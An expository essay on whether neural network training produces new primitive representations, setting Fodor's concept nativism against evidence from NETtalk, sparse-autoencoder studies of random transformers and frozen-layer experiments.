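# Do neural networks gain new primitive representations in training? The evidence from feature formation

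## Fodor's argument and what training does to a network

A neural network starts training with random numbers as its internal settings. By the end, parts of it respond selectively to properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French or whether a phrase has occurred earlier on the page. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, call such an encoded property a feature, and they can now follow features as they form. When a feature appears during training, has the network gained a representation that it lacked?

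Philosophers have long argued over the same question about people. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind, held that nobody can learn a concept that is fundamentally new to them. He used "concept" to mean a mental representation smaller than a whole thought. The concept CHOCOLATE (philosophers write concepts in capitals) lets a person think about chocolate or want it. BIG BLACK CAT is composed of other concepts, while a primitive representation is not composed of other representations in the same system. Most of the dispute is about whether learning can ever produce a new primitive representation.

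### The argument and its three versions

Put together from Fodor's various statements of it, the argument runs as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and to confirm it against evidence.
2. A learner must represent a hypothesis before testing it, and so must already have concepts that express its content.
3. So a learner could already express any concept that it learns, and it cannot learn a concept that it could not express.
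4. Most word-sized concepts (DOG, FORK, CARBURETOR) are primitive, so no combination of other concepts expresses them.
5. Therefore most word-sized concepts are unlearned.

Fodor illustrated his argument with a standard psychology experiment, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) retell in *Radical Concept Nativism* with an invented word. An experimenter shows cards to a subject and tells her after each guess whether the card is "flurg". Suppose that flurg cards are the green ones. The subject may first guess that they are the circles, then see a red circle that is not flurg, and eventually settle on green. She needed the concept GREEN both to form that hypothesis and to notice that the cards supporting it were green. She learned which of her concepts went with the label, but Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning.

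Fodor's argument changed a good deal over thirty years. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he mainly defended the idea that thinking takes place in a language-like inner medium. His conclusion about learning concerned that medium as a whole. He held that nobody can learn a language more expressive than the one they already have. He left it unclear whether combining old concepts into a new complex one counts as learning. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, find him suggesting both answers within two sentences.

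Fodor's 1981 essay on innateness allowed that people might learn complex concepts. A mind could hold such a concept as a candidate, unavailable to reasoning and memory, until the evidence confirmed it. His argument therefore depended on the claim that most word-sized concepts are primitive, which he supported by pointing out that attempts to define them keep failing. For example, the verb "paint" can't just mean "cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. Adding that an agent must do the covering still wrongly includes someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his own shoes. Adding that the agent must intend it still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Fodor thought that prototypes, or typical examples, also failed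 as the inner structure of concepts, because they do not combine. The typical pet fish resembles neither the typical pet nor the typical fish. These arguments led to radical concept nativism, the view that nearly all word-sized concepts are unlearned, because they are primitive and primitives cannot be learned. Cain's defense of the view, *50,000 Innate Concepts?*, notes that Fodor's own count of the entries in the Oxford English Dictionary would put the number at about 500,000. Fodor admitted at the end of the essay that he was not convinced himself.

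By 2008, in *LOT 2*, Fodor had decided that he didn't need the claim about primitives. He argued that to confirm that the C things are the ones that are green or triangular, a learner has to think of things as green or triangular, and so must already have the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Complex concepts are then as unlearnable as simple ones. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence 2011) quotes the book as calling concept learning "per se confused". Fodor had already presented this version of the argument at a conference, whose transcript appeared as *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). He said there that the argument assumes that having a concept consists in being able to think about the property in question, and that being able to sort things by that property is only a symptom of having the concept.

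The 2008 version does not make concepts innate, though. Fodor sketched a two-stage process: a learner first builds a stereotype from examples by ordinary induction, and the brain then settles into a state that is locked onto the property. He did not count the second stage as learning, because it is a neurological process that involves no reasoning. Margolis and Laurence read *LOT 2* as giving up radical nativism, while Rule and Piantadosi treat it as the most extreme form of the doctrine. Much of the disagreement comes from Fodor's changing use of the word "innate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* points out that in 1975 he used it as a synonym for "unlearned". By 2005 he was carefully distinguishing the two terms.

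Evidence from networks bears more on the 1975 and 1981 versions of Fodor's argument than on the last one. The earlier versions imply that learning never adds a primitive, and one can at least look for a counterexample to that. The last version concludes that no concept, simple or complex, can be learned, so which representations are built from which makes no difference to it. Most of Fodor's critics challenge the first premise. Nicholas Shea, Margolis and Laurence, and Susan Carey all describe kinds of learning that involve no hypothesis testing, while Rule and Piantadosi mainly dispute his assumptions about expressive power, structure and possession.

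### Learning, triggering and expressive power

Fodor accepted that adults have concepts that newborns cannot use, but he denied that they acquire them by learning. A bump on the head, a pill or an operation could in principle leave someone with a new concept, but that would not be learning, because none of these is evidence about what the concept applies to. Encounters with cows, by contrast, are evidence about what COW applies to, and if someone acquires the concept by responding to that evidence, the process is to some degree rational.

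Triggering, in Fodor's sense, is like the bump in that neither is a way of learning a concept. The organism is built so that a certain kind of experience makes a certain concept available, roughly as a gosling is built to imprint on the first large moving thing it meets. Cain calls this link "brute-causal", whereas learning is "rational-causal". Triggering doesn't require the experience to resemble the concept. A creature could, for example, be built so that its first sight of a swan gave it the concept SATURN.

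These two options probably do not cover every possibility. In *Fodor's nativism*, Sterelny agrees with Fodor that people mostly do not acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but argues that the experience behind a concept is not arbitrary and that the mind processes it rather than merely being triggered by it. Network training may well fall between the two options too.

Whether a system gains new primitives matters because they can increase its expressive power, the set of contents it can represent with its primitives and its ways of combining them. Suppose a system has three independent yes-or-no concepts, SMALL, RED and CIRCULAR, along with AND, OR and NOT. The three concepts divide objects into 2³ = 8 types, and a category is any choice of which types to include, so the system can express 2⁸ = 256 categories. SMALL OR RED is one of them. A learner who discovers that a new word means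 "small or red" has learned which of the 256 categories the word names, but still can't express any others. Adding STRIPED, which no combination of the other three concepts can express, doubles the number of types to 16 and raises the number of expressible categories to 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Asking whether a learner can gain a primitive is also asking whether learning can ever expand what a mind can think, which is why Laurence and Margolis treat it as central to the puzzle. The question also applies to concepts outside logical vocabulary. If DOG is primitive, a child who acquires it can then think many thoughts that were out of reach before, namely all those that contain DOG.

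### An early test on a machine

Neural networks entered this debate almost at its start. In 1975 Fodor presented his argument at Royaumont, near Paris, at a meeting between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered the nativists there with a thought experiment about the perceptron, a simple learning machine, and published it in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* (Papert, 1980). The machine has a retina and many small detectors, each of which gives a yes-or-no output based on one tiny patch of the retina. A central unit multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When this final output is wrong, the machine adjusts the weights.

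Papert pointed out that the machine can learn to tell whether a picture contains fewer than some given number of blobs, even though no detector sees the whole picture. He relied on a theorem of Euler's. On a grid, the number of corners in a figure, minus the number of edges, plus the number of filled squares, equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Papert spoke of counting blobs, which is right for figures without holes. The counts of corners, edges and filled squares are each sums of local answers, so the central unit can combine them by computing a weighted sum.

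An investigator who studied the perceptron's wiring diagram without knowing the theorem would find nothing in it that resembled number. Papert concluded that even someone who knew both the wiring and the mathematics could not say whether number was innate in the perceptron, because in some senses of "innate" it was and in others it wasn't. That seems right, and the same difficulty remains for networks today. But the perceptron's detectors are fixed, and learning changes only how much each of them counts. His example therefore leaves out the possibility that training changes the detectors too, as it can in a modern network.

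### What training changes

A modern network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. For a whole layer this is *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of constants. The outputs *y* are the layer's activations, which vary with the input. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.

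Before the first training step, a program draws the weights at random, usually from a narrow range around zero. This is called initialization, or step 0. The weights are random because, if all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another.

Training then repeats one operation, often many thousands of times. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how wrong its outputs are. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which lists for every weight how fast *L* would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

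new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient of *L*

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every change therefore depends on the errors the network made on particular examples, which makes training quite unlike a bump on the head. But training never involves writing down a hypothesis about a concept and then testing it. The loss usually concerns only the final output, and nothing specifies what the layers in between should encode. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can look for the same feature at step 0, at step 1,000 and at the end.

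Ordinary training adds no units, so a new feature is not a new part of the network. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. If a layer has *d* units, its activations on a given input are a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. With two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an input that produces activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and one that produces (4, −3) scores zero. The direction exists whatever the weights are, but training can change which inputs push the activations along it and what later layers do as a result.

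A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For instance, directions for wheels and for windows in one layer might feed, through large positive weights, into a direction for cars in the next. Circuits matter here because Fodor would not be persuaded that a network represents a property merely because it sorts its inputs correctly. To find out whether something inside the network represents a property, one has to look at what causes its activity and how the rest of the network uses it.

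A popular tool for finding the directions that matter is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that approximates each activation vector *x* as a constant vector *b* plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ. The *d*'s are directions of fixed length, and the *f*'s, none of them negative, give the strength of each on this input. The SAE's loss has two terms, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ). The first, the reconstruction term, penalizes any difference between *x* and *x̂*. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes total strength and so pushes most of the *f*'s to zero. A larger *λ* gives fewer active directions but a less accurate reconstruction. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the researcher chooses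 *n* and *λ*, and other choices give other dictionaries.

A nativist can reply to any discovery made with these tools that the network's design fixed every possible setting of the weights in advance, and that training only picks one of them. In that sense, the network had all its possible features before it saw any data. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, calls the corresponding claim about children unproblematic but empty, since everyone agrees that whatever develops was able to develop. Experiments can answer the narrower question of what the network represented at step 0, with its particular random weights.

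## NETtalk and what counts as a new representation

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a small network that learns to turn written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. NETtalk is a convenient first case because it is simple enough to describe in full and philosophers have already argued over what its training produced.

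### Inside NETtalk

NETtalk has three layers of units. The input layer takes in seven letters at a time, and the network has to give the phoneme for the middle one, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one is on at a time. These 203 input units feed a hidden layer of 80 units, which feeds 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stand for features of articulation, such as voicing or the height of a vowel, and five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. For the first letter of "cat", the correct output is /k/, which is coded as unvoiced, velar and a stop. The network has 18,629 adjustable weights, and no connection bypasses the hidden layer.

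NETtalk's weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and gradient descent adjusted them after every word. The network was trained on a 1,024-word transcript of a young child's speech. Early on, it separated vowels from consonants but produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so its output sounded like babbling when played through a speech synthesizer. After 50 passes through the transcript, it got 95% of the phonemes right. It also got 78% right in 439 further words from the same child, so it had not just memorized the transcript.

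To see what the hidden layer was doing, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took a network trained on the 1,000 most common English words. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as C pronounced /k/, they averaged the activity of the 80 hidden units over all its occurrences. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then built a tree by joining the closest points into groups and those groups into larger ones. The tree's main division separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same tree. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most units contributed to several regularities, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another.

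They reported this tree only for trained networks. Random weights give each letter an unrelated effect on the hidden units, so there is no obvious reason for A to be near E before training. But English vowels tend to have consonants as neighbors, so averaging over contexts might reveal a faint version of the grouping even then. The training targets also helped separate vowels from other letters. In the code for the correct outputs, one pair of units marks the stress on vowels, while a different pair points toward the stress for the other letters, so the corrections already reflected the distinction. However, the hidden layer had no target of its own, and training produced the grouping there while adjusting the network to output the right phonemes.

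### From information to representation

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, uses NETtalk to argue against Fodor. He starts from a weak notion of information, in which one thing carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the other's probability. In this sense, wet pavement carries information about both rain and street cleaning. A representation must also have conditions under which it is correct, so it can be wrong. His argument has five steps.

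1. Before training, NETtalk's hidden units carry correlational information about many properties of the text but represent none of them.
2. After training, hidden activity falls into two groups of patterns, which represent vowels and consonants.
3. No inference from earlier contents leads from the first state to the second.
4. The change is nonetheless a psychological process, a form of statistical learning.
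5. So a psychological process can produce a new representation without the contents of earlier representations explaining it.

Shea calls the belief that this cannot happen the assumption of explanation-by-content. He thinks it lies behind Fodor's insistence that all learning is hypothesis testing. Many critics had already rejected that view, but most of them still explained new concepts using old ones.

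The third step is easier to see from the learning rule. NETtalk changes the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* in proportion to *δᵢsⱼ*, averaged over recent inputs. Here *sⱼ* is the activity of the sending unit, and *δᵢ* is the receiving unit's share of the error, which is positive when more activity would have reduced the error. Suppose that a hidden unit's random initial weights make it slightly more active for vowels, and that the activity of an output unit for vowel stress is regularly too low when a vowel appears. The product is then positive when vowels appear, so the connection between the two units grows stronger. The same rule adjusts the hidden unit's incoming weights, using errors passed back from the output layer. An accidental correlation is thus one cause of what the unit becomes, but the network has not used it as a premise.

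The second step depends on what gives a state its content. Philosophers disagree about that, so Shea applies two theories. The first is Fodor's own, asymmetric dependence, which has to explain why a mental symbol can respond to things it does not mean. A fox at dusk may make someone think DOG. Fodor says the symbol still means dog because foxes would not trigger it if dogs did not, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. Before training, hidden activity in NETtalk correlates with many properties, and nothing suggests that any of these correlations depends on another. After training, the vowel patterns correlate with both vowels and letters of certain shapes. Shea argues that the shape correlation depends on the vowel correlation, because the network would not have grouped those shapes if grouping vowels had not been useful for pronunciation.

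That claim is open to doubt. NETtalk's input units encode letter identity, so one could equally say that the vowel patterns correlate with vowel sounds only because they correlate with the letters A, E, I, O and U. Shea concedes, when discussing another example, that it is unclear how to assess counterfactuals of this kind.

His second theory, infotel semantics, fits the case better. It belongs to a family of views that tie a state's content to its function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do. On this view, a state represents whichever of its correlates explains why the system came to behave as it does. NETtalk's output units represent phonemes because the experimenters used phonemes as the standard for correcting them. The hidden patterns represent vowels and consonants if the output layer uses the difference between them to arrive at the right phoneme and if this use explains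 why training produced them, but neither condition holds at step 0, before training begins.

The published evidence supports only part of this. The output layer receives information about the text only through the hidden layer, so it must use hidden activity somehow. But the output might depend only on the 79 finer patterns, with the vowels lying close together merely because their correct outputs are alike. To exclude this, someone would have to move hidden activity from the vowel region to the consonant region and check whether the output changed to match. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did damage their network, but they did so by adding random amounts to all the weights, which tested its robustness rather than the effect of the vowel grouping. So the second step is plausible for NETtalk but unproven. The general argument needs only one genuine case, and later networks have allowed much better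 experiments.

### Fodor's dilemma for connectionism

Fodor had a general reason to expect nothing new from networks. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks like NETtalk, hold that representations are distributed, meaning that each one is a pattern of activity across many units. Fodor asked what these representations are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains implement psychology, and nobody supposed that every thought had its own neuron. If they are distributed over other representations, with each unit standing for some small feature, connectionism is the old project of building concepts out of simpler ones. Fodor thought that this project had already failed, for the same reasons he rejected definitions and prototypes.

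Shea replies that a representation can be distributed over units that represent nothing themselves but whose correlations explain how it developed. He distinguishes what bears content when a trained system runs from what explains the system's development, which Fodor assumed had to be the same. On his reading of NETtalk, whole patterns bear the content, but the explanation of learning is about single units and the information they carry. The units therefore do more than implement a psychological process described elsewhere.

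A color-classifying network built by Laakso and Cottrell, which Shea also discusses, makes it more plausible that some units represent nothing. One version takes measurements of the light a patch reflects at 12 wavelengths, writes each as an eight-digit binary number and gives each of the 96 digits its own input unit. A digit means nothing without the other seven in its number. Rule and Piantadosi make a similar point with ordinary computers, which store a text character as a string of bits that contains no simpler characters.

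NETtalk is a less pure example because its input units stand for letters from the start, and the hidden unit that responded only to vowels also looks like a representation. Shea allows for such cases, since his argument requires only that any earlier representations help cause the new one rather than serve as premises from which the network infers it.

### Three senses of "already there"

A nativist who says that a feature was already in the network before training could mean one of three things. This three-way division is the report's own. It builds on Shea's distinction between information and representation, and adds a sense weaker than both.

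In the weakest sense, the feature was there before training as an *available direction*, meaning that the activation space contained the direction, whether or not any input activated it selectively. The untrained NETtalk network has the same 80 hidden units as the trained one, so its activation space also contains the direction from the trained network's average consonant pattern to its average vowel pattern. This follows from geometry alone and is true of every direction in the space, including those that training never uses, so this sense gives nativism very little support.

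A feature was present as *carried information* if activity correlated with the property, so that an outside observer could decode it. The usual evidence is a decoding probe, a classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the activations and then tests on new inputs. The probe has to be simple, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, because a powerful one could compute the property from a layer that contains only the information needed to compute it. A probe would probably have some success on untrained NETtalk, because whether the middle letter is a vowel depends mostly on five input units, and random connections preserve some of the information they receive.

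The strongest sense is a *used representation*, where later computation relies on the activity because it correlates with the property. Testing for this requires changing the activity along the candidate direction, leaving the rest alone, and observing the effect downstream. The output should change in a way that suits the property. For example, moving a consonant's activity toward the vowel region should make the output more like a vowel's. An arbitrary change is not enough, because disturbing the hidden layer changes the output even at step 0, when the weights are random. A match between the change and the property could in principle be a coincidence, so one also needs some account of how training brought it about.

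Fodor's argument requires the strongest sense of "representation", because he held that a learner must already have a concept to frame a hypothesis with it. A learner can't frame a hypothesis with information that only an outside observer can extract.

### When is a new representation primitive?

A network may gain a used representation that is merely a compound of ones it had before. A test for primitives has to distinguish a representation's parts from its causes. On Fodor's view of compounds, anyone who thinks BROWN COW also thinks BROWN and COW, and these parts determine what the whole means. So a representation counts as primitive if no other used representations occur in it as parts and together determine its content. In practice, a researcher would trace the circuit that feeds the candidate and identify which inputs are themselves used representations. The researcher would then intervene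 on those inputs to check whether the candidate's content depends on their combination or whether they are only one way of producing the candidate.

This distinction comes from philosophical work on sustaining mechanisms. A sustaining mechanism is whatever keeps a concept in the right causal relation to the things it is about. Laurence and Margolis used the idea to explain how a child might learn a primitive concept, in an example that Rule and Piantadosi summarize. A child sees a dog for the first time and notices its unfamiliar shape. Children tend to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden essence, so she forms a new symbol for whatever kind of animal this is. Her knowledge of how dogs look now connects DOG with dogs but does not define DOG, so she can discover that some dogs look quite different and still be thinking about the same kind. Earlier representations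 helped produce the concept without becoming parts of it. Laurence and Margolis offered this example to illustrate a strategy, and a full solution would need a better-supported theory of content and of how children acquire concepts.

NETtalk passes the test, with a reservation about expressive power. When the middle letter is A, the input unit for A is on and the units for E, I, O and U are off, yet the hidden layer is in its vowel region. The compound A OR E OR I OR O OR U would need all five letters as parts, and four are missing. A nativist can answer that the disjunction is stored in the weights. That may fairly describe the trained network, but the untrained weights contained no such disjunction, and the network could form one only through training. The reservation is that the input code already distinguishes every letter, so a system that had those letters and the word OR could have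 picked out the vowel letters without any new primitive. NETtalk is therefore better evidence that training can produce a representation without parts than that it can add expressive power.

### Learning or elaborate triggering?

Fodor could accept that training produces new primitives but deny that this is learning, and call it triggering instead. A trigger can be arbitrarily related to the concept it produces, and Daniel Weiskopf points out in *The origins of concepts* that triggering is also insensitive to evidence, since the key stimulus only has to occur. NETtalk's training is neither arbitrary nor insensitive to evidence, because its corrections depend on which letters go with which sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg note that they could have trained the network on any language with the same letters and phonemes.

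Weiskopf replaces Fodor's narrow conception of learning with a broader one. He proposes that learning is a lasting change in a cognitive system that results from a psychological process, responds appropriately to the environment, and improves performance or makes a new task possible. NETtalk clearly meets these conditions, except perhaps the requirement of a psychological process. An outside program computes its errors and changes its weights, which sounds more like altering the network than like the network learning. Weiskopf denies that someone who swallowed a pill and woke up speaking Latin would have learned it, because the pill bypasses memory, attention and perception. But NETtalk's training differs from the pill, which would work the same way whatever the person had read or heard, because every adjustment depends on the network's own activity in response to a particular word and on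 how far its answer was from the correct one.

Shea suggests asking where the information in the finished system came from. Half an hour after birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. They have had no chance to learn this, so the information must come from evolution. Later, a child can recognize John from many angles. Evolution could not have supplied the information about John's face, and the child gets it by seeing him. If this were triggering, it would be an accident that the ability to recognize John came from meeting John. By the same standard, NETtalk learned, because its random starting weights contained no information about English spelling.

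Fodor's later position leaves him another reply. In 2008 he accepted that concepts could arise without hypothesis testing, through a two-stage process of forming a stereotype and then locking, but he attributed locking to an innate endowment. He suggested that the brain's possible states might form a landscape with basins, or attractors, into which activity tends to settle. Once a learner had formed a stereotype close enough to a basin, the brain would settle into it and have the concept. Rule and Piantadosi point out that he took the landscape's initial shape to be innate but allowed that maturation or learning might alter it.

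Gradient descent also resembles a slide downhill, but the landscape is the loss, which measures errors on particular examples. Training on another language would change that landscape. A nativist might take the near-identical trees of the three NETtalk networks as a sign that they slid into the same basin, but the location of that basin depends on the training data. The architecture also shapes the landscape, so the network contributes something, though the part that concerns vowels comes largely from the data. Shea also objects that Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from his own proposal, because a jump from stereotype to concept that no inference explains could be the kind of psychological process that Fodor had ruled out.

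Someone who wants learning to involve reasons may prefer another mechanism Weiskopf describes, called coining. The learner first judges, on evidence, that there is a category worth thinking about, and then introduces a new mental symbol for it. For example, a teacher might call several very different objects "fragile". The child thinks of the property the teacher is calling "fragile" and coins a symbol for it. The symbol stands directly for the property of being fragile and does not abbreviate her description, which she may soon forget. She has good reason to coin the symbol, but coining it is not an inference, because she could not reason with the symbol beforehand. Coining is more obviously rational than anything in NETtalk, which never judges that there are vowels. But it requires a learner who can already describe what she is trying to name, and NETtalk's hidden layer began with no such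 resources.

### Possession by degrees

These arguments all treat having a concept as a matter of yes or no. Rule and Piantadosi propose a graded measure. Let *T*(*c*) be the total information, in bits, needed to specify a concept *c*, and let *R*(*c*) be the amount that the learner must extract from the environment in order to select *c*. The degree of possession is then

*T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*),

which is the amount that the learner supplies.

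They illustrate the measure with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. A program with an ordinary keyboard can produce the book only if someone types all of it, so the program hardly possesses the text. A program with a single button that prints the whole book possesses almost all of it. A third program has 19 unlabeled buttons, one for each chapter. There are 19! ways of ordering them, so the user has to supply log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits and the program supplies the rest. All three programs can produce the same texts, but they differ in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain.

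The measure gives a good answer to the nativist who says that the architecture fixed every possible weight setting in advance. Training does select from a fixed space, but selecting takes information, and we can ask where that information came from. In NETtalk's case, singling out A, E, I, O and U takes roughly 16 bits, because there are 65,780 ways to choose five letters from 26. If the untrained network favors no set of five, *R* is about as large as *T*, and the network possesses almost none of the distinction. A network whose designers had already wired the five letters together would possess nearly all of it.

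The calculation also explains why a successful probe proves little about an untrained network. To train the probe, a researcher labels the examples as vowels or consonants, and those labels supply the missing bits about which letters belong together. The probe can then use them to find vowels in activity that carries information about them.

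## What an untrained network already contains

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined NETtalk's hidden layer only after training. Researchers have since run the same tests on both trained and random networks, and the random ones often do surprisingly well. At first sight, this favors the nativist view.

### Readable latents in random language models

Much of this work uses transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Another table, the unembedding, turns the final total into a prediction of the next token.

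In trained transformers, SAEs find latents that respond to recognizable topics and constructions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs also find such latents in untrained transformers. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from step 0, before training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They trained SAEs on the residual stream at various layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream had dimensions and kept only the 32 strongest on each token, a limit that replaces the sparsity term.

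They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model at step 0, before training. For the second, they replaced every weight in the trained model with a random number drawn from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. The third also had random layers but kept the trained embeddings and unembedding. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding at each occurrence of a token, so two occurrences of "dog" received unrelated inputs.

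A separate language model then graded a sample of the latents. For each one, it read passages on which the latent was active, wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to, and used that explanation to classify passages as correctly or incorrectly marked. For the largest Pythia model, the grades of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored little better than chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored further below the trained version.

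The latents differed despite their similar grades. In the step-0 model, a latent at layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. In a version with random layers and trained embeddings, a latent at layer 28 responded to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The trained model also had single-word latents, but it had one at layer 8 that responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

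To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has three bits. In trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer. In random models, it is lower and does not rise with depth. High entropy alone does not make a latent abstract, since the noise control's latents also had high entropy but made no sense to the grader. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many tokens and were easy to explain.

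The latents in the random models represent simple information carried forward from the input. The embedding table gives every token its own vector before any training, and that vector remains part of the running total as the layers add their random outputs. An SAE can recover the vector, but this does not show that the network uses it. A common check is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This check is uninformative for a random model because its predictions are very poor with or without the replacement.

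Only the step-0 version is fully untrained. The others get the scale of their weights from training, and one also gets its embeddings from training. In larger models, the versions with rescaled weights resembled the trained model more closely on some measures than the step-0 version did.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the readable latents. The first is that random layers preserve structure that the input already has. A layer can encode more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature strengths, most of them near zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an SAE can still look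 for it.

The other explanation is that random layers amplify sparse structure or even create it. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinear step. SAEs could describe the outputs with less total activity than the inputs for the same accuracy, even when the inputs were plain noise. The same happened with word vectors. The experiments support both explanations but do not settle which matters more in a full transformer.

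Neither explanation does much to support Fodor's view. If random layers preserve structure, the structure comes from the text and its division into tokens. If they create it, some of it may correspond to nothing in the text. The first explanation also suggests that language is an unusually easy case, because most words are rare and a rare word is already a meaningful unit. Important chess patterns, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

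A stricter test is to compare how latents relate to one another in random and trained networks. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues trained SAEs on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and on a copy in which they randomized everything except the embeddings. The SAEs reconstructed both sets of activations about equally well. Lan and colleagues paired latents whose activity correlated across the same text and discarded pairs if the tokens that activated them most strongly had no keyword in common. They then rotated one space to fit the other and tested whether the paired directions were arranged similarly. They found very little similarity, even when they compared the same layer in both networks.

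This result is weaker than it sounds. Only about 1% of the pairs survived the filtering. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same trained network from different random seeds, similarity at matching layers averaged only 0.376, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatch with the random network therefore comes from the SAEs. The experiment also used the smallest Pythia model, for which the automatic grades had already separated the trained network from the random one fairly well.

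### What random layers can compute

A random network might contain useful operations even if it contains few interesting features. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. For one task, they trained 203,776 parameters and left about 25 million fixed.

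The experiments used four tasks with definite right answers. Modular addition means adding two numbers and returning to zero at 199, as a clock does at 12. In the retrieval task, the network receives a sequence of markers and values and must output the value that followed a particular marker. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether a string of parentheses balances. The table gives the accuracy on test examples for networks with 1,024 dimensions.

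| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Unembedding only | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already perform these tasks and only needs a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. They describe training here as "subspace selection", because the learned embeddings steer activity into a small part of the activation space where the frozen layers happen to compute the right thing. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% when all the weights were trained. The activity was spread across many units, so training did not find a small subnetwork. The embeddings also arranged the numbers in circles,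 as they do in fully trained networks.

The column for training only the unembedding gives the best evidence about the starting state. This training amounts to fitting a probe to the activity of a random network. It is also close to how Papert's perceptron worked, with fixed detectors and an adjustable final unit. On modular addition, the probe fitted 48% of the sums it was trained on, but on new sums it did no better than guessing among 199 answers. So a simple probe could not decode the sum from the network's activity. It was much easier to decode whether parentheses balance, though a crude transformer that only added up the earlier tokens also did well on that task.

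At step 0, the random network already had a part of its activation space in which its layers would add numbers if the numbers arrived in the right form. This is more than an available direction, because it includes an operation on the inputs. But the network was not yet using it as a representation, because the number tokens did not arrive in that form until the embeddings were trained.

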